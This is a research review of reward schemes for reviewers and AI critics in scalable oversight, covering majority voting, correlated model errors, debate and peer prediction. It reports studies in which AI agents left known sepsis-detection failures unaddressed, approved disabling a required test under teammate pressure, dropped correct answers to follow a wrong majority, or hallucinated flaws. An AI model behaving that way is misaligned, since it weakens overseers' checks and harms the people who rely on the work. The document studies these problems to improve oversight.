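# Rewarding correct minority objections in AI oversight

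## Why a correct objection can go unpaid

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. The usual definition comes from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) divides it into two jobs: training a model so that honesty is its best policy, and catching a model in use when it states a falsehood or does harm. Many proposals add human or AI reviewers, which raises the question of how to reward them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such a protocol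 in production, so much of the evidence about rewards comes from small experiments and from older work on crowdsourcing and forecasting.

A critic is a person or model whose task is to find flaws in an answer. An objection is a report that a piece of work is wrong or unsafe, and a judge is the person or model that decides whether the objection stands. Ground truth is the correct verdict, known from a trusted source other than the reviewers, such as a test that makes a program crash or the outcome of a forecast event. The reward for a human reviewer is usually money, while for a model it is a number that a training program uses to make some behaviours more frequent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" in this sense, without assuming that the model reasons about rewards.

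Suppose an AI system submits a change to a piece of software and ten reviewers assess it. Eight approve it, and two report a real flaw. Those two have made a correct minority objection, but the overseer has no ground truth and sees only eight approvals and two objections.

### Paying reviewers to agree

The simplest rule pays a reviewer whose report matches someone else's. Economists call this output agreement. Its best-known use is a 2004 online game in which two strangers see the same picture and score points when they type the same label.

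Suppose one of the two objectors, just before filing her report, is 90% sure of the flaw and expects 80% of her peers to approve. The rule gives her a reward of 1 if her verdict matches that of a randomly drawn peer, and 0 otherwise. Her expected reward is therefore 0.8 for approving and 0.2 for objecting. Her confidence in the flaw doesn't enter the calculation, so these figures would be the same if she were certain. Objecting has an even lower expected reward if she must match the majority of the other nine instead of one peer. If each of the nine approves independently with probability 0.8, a majority approves about 98% of the time, and the expected reward for objecting falls to 0.02.

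The rule does work when whatever a reviewer has seen makes it more likely than not that a peer saw the same thing, a condition that *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) sets out for the two-verdict case. An obvious flaw meets this condition because anyone who notices it can assume that others did too, but a subtle flaw does not, and subtle flaws are the main reason to pay for ten reviewers. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists motivating people who believe they are in the minority as one of the field's two main challenges.

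Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, worked out what such payments elicit. A player who recognises a woodcock types "bird", because the other player may not know woodcocks. Waggoner and Chen prove that, in general, the rule supports reports of what all players know, and know that the others know, but not of private knowledge. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment schemes, calls output agreement a disguised guessing game about majority opinion.

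An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, as when two drivers both keep to the right. In a truthful equilibrium, each reviewer does best by being honest if the others are honest. But ten reviewers who approve everything unread are also in equilibrium, because each collects the full payment every time and would collect nothing for being the only one to read the work and object. Waggoner and Chen show that such uninformative equilibria are virtually impossible to design away when no one can verify the reports.

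UMA, a protocol that settles factual disputes for blockchain applications such as betting markets, applies a rule of this kind with real money. Holders of its token vote on each dispute, and according to UMA's *FAQs*, the correct answer is the one that reaches 65% of the staked tokens. Voters on the wrong side lose 0.1% of their stake to voters on the right side, and so "voters are incentivized to vote with the majority." UMA drops this penalty in votes on its own governance so that people can vote their personal opinions. It defends the rule for disputes by arguing that a corrupted result would wreck the token's value, which gives every holder a reason to keep results honest. That is a reason to protect the system as a whole, but it does little for one voter who has noticed something the rest have missed. *Accord* (2026) reports that in March 2025 a single actor with about a quarter of UMA's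 voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million market. Under the rule as UMA describes it, anyone who votes against such an outcome counts as incorrect and loses part of their stake.

### The same rule inside model training

Developers can apply majority matching to a model's own answers, usually through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This reinforcement-learning method samples a group of answers to one question, scores each, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one answer out of four scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so training makes the answer that scored 1 more likely and the other three less likely. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses GRPO on questions without an answer key by treating the most frequent answer in the group as correct.

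If the ten reviewers' verdicts were ten samples from one model under that scheme, the eight approvals would score 1 and the two objections 0, for an average of 0.8. Each approval would be 0.2 above the average and each objection 0.8 below it, so training would push each correct objection down four times as hard as it pushed each approval up. If the reward were based on ground truth instead, the average would be 0.2 and each objection would be 0.8 above it.

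In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual mathematics problems through this kind of training. Problems on which a model got worse outnumbered problems it newly learned by about 31 to 1 (21.6% against 0.7%). For one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the majority answer was still changing, and in 3.3% after it had settled. The average score did not reveal these losses because the model was also getting more consistent on problems it could already solve. The damage varied greatly between models. On the same benchmark, it affected 53.8% of problems for Llama and 0.8% for the stronger Qwen3-4B. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) found that the winning answer emerges from a short race among answers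 that start out close together. Once an answer had settled, it did not change for any of the 1,792 questions that stayed in training.

There is good evidence, however, that majority voting can train a model toward the correct answer even on questions the majority gets wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared the updates produced by majority voting with those produced by a true answer key, and found that on average they point in the same direction. This is because a model learns from many questions at once, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the answer to it. Among 76 questions on which the majority was wrong, the combined update still pushed toward the correct answer on 82%. Wrong votes cancel out when their errors are unrelated. Flipping 30% of the true labels at random preserved the direction of training, but flipping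 the same share by a rule common to all questions did not.

The two sets of findings are probably compatible. Lin and colleagues trained on small fixed sets of questions, and Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when a model returns to the same questions until its errors accumulate. They also expect trouble when errors are shared, as with widespread misconceptions. This second condition matters more for oversight. Ten reviewers built on similar models would likely have correlated errors, meaning they would tend to make the same mistake on the same item. When errors are correlated, eight approvals of flawed work are more than a one-off accident, because training on them teaches the models to repeat the mistake.

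### When the test never comes

An overseer who has the ground truth can use a much better tool, a proper scoring rule, which pays forecasters the most on average when they state their real probabilities. One such rule pays 1 minus the square of the error. Under it, a reviewer who believes the chance of a flaw is 90% and says so expects 0.91. She expects 0.90 if she rounds up to certainty, and 0.42 if she reports 20% to fit in with her peers. Honesty is her best strategy whatever the other nine reviewers do, provided that she cares only about her average payment.

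Lehmann points out that the rule still favors honest reports when a check is unlikely, since multiplying every payment by the same small probability leaves their order unchanged. But it makes the expected payments smaller without reducing the work of finding a flaw. A reviewer may need a day of reading to find a real one, and she spends that day before she knows whether there is anything to find and long before anyone tests her report.

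Suppose the overseer keeps the agreement rule but adds a bonus of 10 for any objection that a later test confirms, and one objection in fifty gets tested. To a reviewer who is 90% sure, the bonus is worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.02, or 0.18. Her expected reward is now 0.38 for objecting and 0.8 for approving, so she still keeps quiet. The bonus would have to exceed 33 to change her mind, not counting any compensation for the day of reading.

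Even one in fifty may be an overestimate. Nobody has much reason to reopen work that eight of ten reviewers approved, unless the overseer checks some cases at random. If the software fails two years later, someone has to connect the failure with the old objection, find the reviewer and pay her. Lehmann's extreme example is a forecast of global catastrophe, where a payment after the event is useless to the person who was right.

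Plain output agreement also discourages reviewers from reading the work. If a reviewer believes that 80% of her peers will approve whatever she finds, she expects a reward of 0.8 for approving without looking and at most 0.8 − *c* for looking first, where *c* is the effort of looking. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI-assisted research, describes a similar problem in academic peer review, where reviewers can face pressure to check less even when they and the researchers would both prefer a more productive scientific community.

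### Why a fee for every objection fails

Paying reviewers a fee for objecting encourages false objections, meaning objections to sound work, as well as true ones. With a fee of 0.7 on top of the agreement payment, the objector expects to earn 0.9 by objecting instead of 0.2. That is more than the 0.8 she expects from not objecting, so she speaks. But a reviewer who read the work and found nothing wrong has the same expected earnings, and so does one who didn't read it, so all ten now do better by objecting. Once reviewers expect each other to object, the agreement payment favours objecting as well.

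Agarwal and colleagues have a model that makes the difficulty exact. An auditor decides whether to send an answer on for a full review. She receives *C* if the answer turns out to be wrong, loses *F* if it turns out to be sound, and pays *A* for the audit either way. If *s* is the probability that the answer is sound, her expected gain is

(1 − *s*)*C* − *sF* − *A*.

Let *C* be 1, *F* be 0.5 and *A* be 0.1. An auditor who is 90% sure of a flaw has *s* = 0.1 and gains 0.75 by sending the answer on. An auditor who thinks the answer is 95% likely to be sound would lose 0.525, so the payment gives only the first a reason to send it on. With a flat fee, the auditor is paid whether the answer is wrong or sound, so *s* drops out of the formula and she flags everything as long as the fee exceeds the cost of the audit.

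So the penalty *F* is necessary, and someone has to decide when to impose it. In this basic model the full review always reaches the right verdict. But when the verdict comes from the other reviewers, *F* falls on the two people who were right. Agarwal and colleagues stress another awkward consequence of the formula, which is that as the AI's work improves, *s* rises and the gain from auditing falls. With the numbers above, an auditor who knows only the general quality of the work stops sending answers on once more than 60% of them are sound. Auditors therefore gain least from careful inspection where flaws are rarest, even though eight reviewers out of ten are likely to miss a rare flaw.

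False objections are a practical problem with AI critics too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments, model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critics also hallucinated problems. Each invented problem takes up the judge's time, and a judge who has dismissed many of them has reason to doubt the next objection.

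### Search, report and belief

A reward scheme must therefore give someone a reason to look for the flaw, give the finder a reason to report it, and get a correct report believed. Success at one of these does not ensure success at the others.

An experiment with AI teams shows that agents can fail to look for problems and, separately, fail to report the ones they find. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had one managing agent and eight coding agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and compared it with a program built by a single agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program; with the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. Agents responsible for one module might never run the whole program, and so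 never see its failures. Agents that did see the failures might ignore them, explain them away or leave them to someone else. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead, together with a written safety specification, did. The experiment did not test which rewards for objecting would work, but a bonus for reporting failures would not have helped when an agent never ran the program, because it had seen no failures to report.

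Social pressure can also affect a reviewer who already has the facts. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), the model Opus 5.5 approved switching off a required software test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43 to 48% when four or more backed the request.

A correct objection can go unpaid because the judge does not believe it. An overseer with eight approvals, two objections and no other evidence would often be sensible to side with the eight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure, the agent score difference, of how far a scheme favours the truth in front of a judge. It is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, minus the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing an agent argue for that. A judge who believes a truthful agent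 with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6 produces a difference of about 0.29. If a judge finds correct and false objections equally convincing, the difference is zero. A payment based on the judge's verdict then gives an objector no more for finding a real flaw than for inventing one, which requires no searching.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* proposes rewarding reviewers based on independently adjudicated evidence rather than agreement with an AI's recommendation. Its simulations did not test this proposal, which still requires an adjudicator who can tell a good objection from a bad one.

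## How often the minority is right, and how groups silence it

An overseer loses by siding with the majority only when the minority is right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens when three language models from different companies discuss a question and then vote. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six public benchmarks. Each model first answered alone. In two further rounds, it read the others' answers and either kept or changed its own, giving a reason.

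After the discussion, the models still disagreed two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the lone model was right on 175 of them (25.5%). The lone model's accuracy ranged from 14.0% on a test of what pronouns refer to, to 47.0% on a test of everyday knowledge. The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions. An overseer who always knew when to side with the lone model would have been right on 84.3%. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the rates would probably differ for stronger ones.

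An overseer who sees only the votes should still back the majority, because the lone model was wrong about 2.9 times as often as it was right (511 splits against 175). To justify overturning the vote, she needs other evidence that appears at least 2.9 times as often when the lone model is right as when it is wrong.

### Telling a right minority from a wrong one

He and colleagues looked for such signs in the discussion logs. They described each split with 22 numbers. Ten describe behaviour, such as whether the lone model held its position throughout, how often each side brought new arguments, and how often the models endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the votes. The other eight come from GPT-4o, which graded the reasoning on both sides without seeing the correct answer. A small classifier built from decision trees estimated the probability that the lone model was right, and the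 system overturned the vote only when that probability exceeded a threshold. He and colleagues set the threshold separately for each benchmark, requiring the system to keep at least 95% of correct majority decisions.

| Rule for overturning the majority | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the lone model | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o reads the log and rules | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
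| Classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |

When the classifier overruled the majority, it was right 81.2% of the time, but it identified only 22.3% of the correct minorities. It did best on grade-school mathematics, where all 11 of its reversals were correct. A lone model that points out an arithmetic error leaves a clear trace in the log. Most of the useful information came from the models' behaviour, as the classifier kept 73% of its gain with the ten behavioural numbers alone.

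GPT-4o as a judge rescued more correct minorities but did more harm than good. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that it shares with the debating models. Their figures also suggest a simpler problem, which is that the judge was not selective enough. It sided with the lone model in 40% of the splits where that model was right and in 18% of those where it was wrong. That ratio of about 2.2 is better than chance but below the 2.9 needed to beat the majority. The classifier's ratio was nearly 13, but it was trained on splits with known answers and had a threshold to prevent wrong reversals. A judge that intervened only when very confident might have done better.

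The 81.2% precision is probably optimistic, since He and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same questions for which they report results. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain falls from 1.7 points to 1.1. Paying objectors could lower the precision further. In six of the nine wrong reversals, a mistaken lone model had behaved much as a correct one does, for instance by holding its position and adding seemingly independent arguments, even though nobody was rewarding it for this. If objectors earned money whenever the classifier took their side, they would have a reason to do the same whether or not the flaw was real.

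### How many votes a panel is worth

Language models do not err independently, so they fail a condition of the jury theorem, the usual reason for trusting a majority. The theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, says that the majority of a larger panel is more likely to be right if each voter is right more often than not and voters err independently.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, below the best single model at 0.905. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, which matters because an overseer without ground truth may not know which model is best.

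At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group in some sense "knows" the answer. But if 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. The 22 questions (about 7% of the total) on which only one to three models were right are a better guide to the value of objections. Some of those correct answers may also be lucky guesses, because several of the hardest questions depended on a document or a court ruling that the models had not seen.

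To measure correlated errors, researchers mark which items each reviewer got wrong and compute the correlation between every pair of reviewers. If *k* reviewers have an average correlation of *r*, their votes are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula, which comes from survey statistics, to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine votes worth about 2.2. At that correlation, no number of additional judges would bring the total above 2.6.

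Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would achieve. However, Kohli's ground truth was the majority label among 100 people, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

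*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder case, in which ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, implying a correlation of about 0.2. At that correlation, the eight approvals in the software example would count for roughly 3.3 independent votes and the two objections for roughly 1.7. The majority would still lead, but by about two to one instead of four to one.

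A panel can be useful even when it has few effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, 21 judge configurations amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, which suggests that an overseer should recruit reviewers from several families.

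The benefit of doing so may be small. Suppose two reviewers each miss a proportion *p* of flaws, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. The proportion that both miss is

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.3, both miss 3.7%. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces this to 2.8%, while keeping it at 0.3 and halving each reviewer's miss rate reduces it to 1.7%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested the general version of this calculation on 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier,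 the share rose slightly. A more accurate second reviewer may therefore help more than one that is merely different.

Reasoning at length can make a model's mistakes more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off and sampled eight answers to each question. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. Reasoning also reduced how often the models were wrong, and the two effects on voting roughly cancelled out. But when a reasoning model is wrong, there is less disagreement among its samples to signal the mistake.

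Weighting votes by the model's confidence did not beat a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations that Althoubi tested. The "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted, has also done poorly with language models.

### What discussion does to a correct minority

Reviewers could also talk before they vote, so that the one who has seen the flaw can explain it. Researchers often call this multi-agent debate, although it involves no separate judge. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) argues that such debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged. In the paper's mathematical model, each agent keeps a tally for each possible answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to its tally. An agent with a tally of three for the correct answer and two for a wrong one gives the correct answer with probability 0.6. It then adds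 one to an answer's tally each time it sees that answer in the group.

When five such agents all see each other's answers, three of the five answers are correct on average, so the average tally becomes six to four and the probability of a correct answer is still 0.6. Some discussions move an agent toward the truth and others move it away, but the average probability does not change, which makes the process a martingale.

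Discussion can even make the group's vote slightly less accurate. A majority of these five agents is right 68.3% of the time before the discussion and 66.7% after one round. The drop occurs because all five have now seen the same answers and are more likely to err together. Experiments by Choi and colleagues are consistent with this. Five copies of the model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% over seven benchmarks when they only voted, and at most 73.8% under nine versions of debate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%.

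The theorem assumes that agents count answers and ignore the quality of the arguments. Choi and colleagues also tried a version of debate in which any agent that reached the correct answer had to keep it. After five rounds, average accuracy was 83%, compared with 71% without this rule. Nobody could use the rule in practice because it requires the answer key, but the difference suggests how much accuracy groups lose when correct agents abandon their answers.

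In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) found that discussion helped teams of agents a great deal on one kind of logic puzzle. The agents had to work out which characters were knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) or spies (who may do either). Discussion raised the share of puzzles solved from 17% to 69% with four characters, and from 3% to 36% with eight. Listeners can check arguments about these puzzles, a possibility the tally model leaves out. Some of the gain may also come from the extra reasoning, since the agents reviewed the characters one at a time.

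In Wu and colleagues' study, the majority still strongly influenced agents. Agents in a correct majority stayed correct more than 97% of the time. Agents in a wrong majority corrected themselves in 34.4% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Agents in the minority were more likely to keep a correct answer than to correct a wrong one, so a lone agent with the right answer often kept it. Persuading the others was harder, and wrong majorities were rarely reversed. But of all the changes of position the study tracked, these reversals had the strongest positive association with final accuracy.

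Models vary widely in how often they give in when they alone have the right answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked four open-weight models questions such as "What is the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia?" After a model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Qwen3.5-4B then gave in on 8% of questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%.

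Ni and Zou wanted to know whether the models that gave in had lost track of the original reasoning. The correct answer, Madrid, depends on the premise that the country is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. They looked for this premise with a Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates from a model's intermediate activations which words it is disposed to produce. In Qwen3.5-4B, the premise appeared among the 100 top-ranked word fragments 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated entity did. The difference was 22 points for Qwen3.6-27B, 24 for Gemma and only 3 for Llama. When Ni and Zou hid the model's own earlier answer from it, Llama's difference rose to 25 points.

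Ni and Zou stress that a model can represent a premise without believing it. Artificially strengthening the premise in the activations restored the original answer in up to 41% of cases for the smaller Qwen model and 19% for the larger, but had almost no effect on Gemma or Llama. The hidden premises are also not ready to be used as votes, because when the models debated freely, the votes inferred from their activations after the first round were no more accurate than the stated ones.

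Hiding a model's own earlier answer from it raised the share of questions on which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89%, but lowered Llama's share from 90% to 71%. Whether reminding reviewers of their first verdict protects them therefore depends on the model. Recording every verdict before the discussion starts is safer, because the overseer can then still count an objection that its author later drops.

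### When each agent leaves the problem to another

Agents can also stay silent when no majority opposes them. In the sepsis experiment, agents in a team often left failures for others to handle, and Srinivasan and colleagues estimated how much this diffusion of responsibility mattered. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered harm to patients or tried to fix it. Across five Claude models, a single agent's program caught an estimated 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team's. Adjusting for whether anyone tested the program reduced the difference to 18 points, adjusting for discovery reduced it to 17, and adjusting for attempted fixes reduced it to 4. Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

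Adjusting for attempted fixes shrinks the gap between teams and single agents the most, which suggests that ignoring known failures did more damage than not looking for failures. This is uncertain, because the size of each reduction depends partly on the order of the adjustments. The annotating model also had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the same behaviours explained less of the gap.

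Neither telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system nor requiring agents to escalate concerns to the manager reliably helped. The safety lead, which had authority to change any file, worked well in the sepsis task for three of the five models, even without the written specification. The specification seems to have worked differently, making agents' decisions more cautious but hardly affecting how often they tested the program or discovered harm. Reward designs should probably ensure that someone in particular gains from reporting a failure or answers for missing it, because an agent that shares a bonus with eight colleagues can wait for one of them to speak.

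### Assigned and sincere dissenters

Human organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. *how to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), an extract from her book, describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others also preferred a low amount. Another group member either agreed with them or argued for a high amount. Participants believed this dissent was either the person's true opinion or a role the experimenter had assigned. The scripted arguments were identical in both cases.

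The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then compared groups by the number and quality of their solutions. They tested a sincere dissenter against three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to agree with the assigned position and one known to disagree with it. Groups with the sincere dissenter did better than groups with any of the three.

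In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that a majority's power lies in its unanimity. One challenger can free others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong, but it is hard to argue properly with someone who is only pretending to disagree. This gives human groups a reason to tolerate some false objections. The experiments measured people's thoughts and solutions, not whether they accepted a correct objection, so they don't show that a correct objector would win the vote.

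## Peer prediction, or scoring reports against other reports

An overseer without ground truth can still compare reviewers' reports with one another. Output agreement is the crudest way to do this. Economists and computer scientists have designed subtler payment rules, known as peer prediction, which reward a report for what it reveals about other people's reports. These rules aim for a truthful equilibrium, in which a reviewer who expects the others to report honestly does best by reporting honestly too, even when expecting to lose the vote.

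### Scoring a forecast instead of a match

The approach takes its name from a paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Under their rule, a buyer on a shopping website simply reports her experience with a product. The website uses her report to forecast what another buyer will report, and pays her according to how accurate that forecast turns out to be. With a logarithmic scoring rule, her payment is

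ln *P*(other buyer's report | her report).

In Miller and colleagues' example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product satisfies 85% of buyers and a bad one satisfies 45%. A dissatisfied buyer calculates that the next buyer has a 54% chance of being satisfied, so if the website paid her for agreeing with the next buyer, she would lie. Under the forecasting rule, if she complains honestly, the website forecasts 54%, and her expected score is 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46, or −0.69. If she claims to be satisfied, the website forecasts 71%, which she knows is too high, and her expected score is −0.75.

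The website can add a constant to all the scores so that nobody owes money, and scale them up until they cover the effort of forming an opinion. Neither change affects which report is best. But the website has to know all the probabilities in the example, and the buyers have to agree with them.

### Paying more for rare agreement

Output agreement pays a constant *C* for every match, however common the report. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, instead divide the payment for a match by how common the report is. A customer who gets a faulty item from a popular brand may still expect most other customers to be satisfied, but her experience should raise her estimate of how many had the same problem. The peer truth serum rewards that increase. If both people report *x*, each receives

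*C* / *R*(*x*),

where *R*(*x*) is the share of earlier reports that were *x*. If their reports differ, they receive nothing.

Suppose objections make up 10% of reports and *C* is 1. A reviewer finds a flaw and thinks a random peer will object to the same work with probability 0.3. Her expected payment is 0.3/0.1 = 3 for objecting and 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 for approving. She therefore does much better by objecting, although she will probably be in the minority. The objector in the software example, who expected 80% of her peers to approve, would also speak up, because her expected payment would be 2 for objecting and 0.89 for approving.

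Now suppose the flaw is so hard to see that the probability of a peer objecting is only 0.05. Objecting earns 0.5 and approving earns 1.06, so she keeps quiet. She expects fewer objections than usual, even though she has found a flaw, because the 10% average comes mostly from work with obvious flaws, and she has seen that this work has none. In general, objecting earns more than approving when she thinks a peer is more likely to object to this work than to an average piece of work. Her confidence in the flaw matters only if it changes that estimate.

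The rule also gives reviewers some reason to read the work. A reviewer who reads nothing knows only the overall frequencies, so she expects 0.1/0.1 = 1 for objecting and 0.9/0.9 = 1 for approving. Suppose a reviewer who reads finds a flaw 10% of the time, and that when she does, a peer objects to the same work with probability 0.3. If everyone is honest, reading raises her average payment to 1.22, and the overseer can increase *C* until the extra 0.22 covers the effort. This gain depends on peers seeing some of the same flaws, so searching for flaws that only she could find would earn her nothing extra.

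### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, wanted to motivate careful work when the overseer can observe neither the truth nor the effort. Their rule compares reports across several tasks. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe it as follows. The overseer secretly picks a bonus task that two reviewers have both assessed, along with two penalty tasks, one from each reviewer's remaining work. Each reviewer then receives

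Two reporters gain 1 point if their reports on the bonus task match and lose 1 point if their reports on the two different penalty tasks match.

The subtraction removes the agreement that would occur by chance. Two reviewers who approve everything match on the bonus task, but they also match on the penalty tasks, so they earn nothing. With the figures above, honest reviewers would agree on 86% of bonus tasks and 82% of penalty pairs, so they would earn an average of 0.04 per bonus task. The margin is small because objections are rare, so the overseer would have to multiply the payments by a large factor to compensate reviewers for a day of reading.

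The rule works with two possible verdicts as long as reviewers' observations are positively correlated, but it can fail with more than two. Suppose essay graders use a scale of one to five. When one grader thinks an essay deserves a one, a peer is more likely to think it deserves a two. Both can then earn more by reporting a one whenever they think the essay deserves a one or a two. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. The condition that rules out merging grades this way held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with more.

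Their alternative, called correlated agreement, counts two reports *i* and *j* as agreeing when

*P*(*i*, *j*) − *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*) > 0,

meaning that they occur together more often than chance would predict. "Minor flaw" and "serious flaw" could then count as agreement. As *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains, the overseer must know for each pair of observations whether the correlation is positive or negative. Shnayder and colleagues also give a version that estimates this from a large number of reports.

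### What a lone discoverer earns

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) groups output agreement, the peer truth serum and the multi-task rules together because they all average simple scores for agreement. The table shows the scores that a reviewer who has found a flaw would expect under each of them, and under Miller and colleagues' forecasting rule, when 10% of reports are objections. The scores for the forecasting rule are based on the assumption that the overseer puts the probability of a peer objecting at 0.3 after an objection and 0.08 after an approval.

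| Rule | Peer objects with probability 0.3: object / approve | Peer objects with probability 0.05: object / approve |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.05 / 0.95 |
| Forecasting rule | −0.61 / −0.82 | −0.40 / −0.20 |
| Peer truth serum | 3.00 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 1.06 |
| Multi-task rule | 0.20 / −0.20 | −0.05 / 0.05 |

All the rules except output agreement reward a minority whose evidence is partly visible to peers, but all four penalise anyone who alone has found the evidence, however sure she is.

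An overseer using the forecasting rule could let reviewers mark an objection as "subtle" and then lower the forecast to 0.05. Honest reporting would again earn more, but only by about 0.006, because a flaw that nobody else can see is almost no help in predicting what others will report. Scaling up the payments until that difference covered a day's work would make all the other payments enormous.

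### Blanket reports and different starting beliefs

The calculations so far assume that the other reviewers are honest. If everyone objects to everything under the peer truth serum, each match earns 1/0.1 = 10, compared with an average of 1.22 for honest reading. The reward falls as objections fill the tally, but until then reviewers earn a great deal without providing any information. Approving everything earns 1.11, slightly less than honesty. Under the multi-task rule, objecting to everything and approving everything both earn nothing. However, reviewers can still coordinate on something easy to see, such as the length of an essay, as Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*.

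These rules usually also assume a common prior, meaning reviewers start with the same beliefs about how often flaws occur and how often people notice them. Faltings and colleagues prove that no rule of their kind, in which reviewers report only what they observed, can make honesty the best strategy for every set of starting beliefs. Suppose one reviewer expects objections to 10% of work and finds a flaw, while another expects objections to 40% and finds nothing. Both might conclude that a peer will object to this work with probability 0.3. Since the payment depends only on the reports, the same report is best for both, and one of them gains by lying. With the peer truth serum and a tally of 10%, each expects a payment of 3 for objecting, so the second reviewer files a false objection.

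Publishing the tally helps because reviewers can adopt it as their starting belief. This is probably realistic for routine work with a long record of reviews, but less so for a new kind of AI output, where reviewers have little evidence to use.

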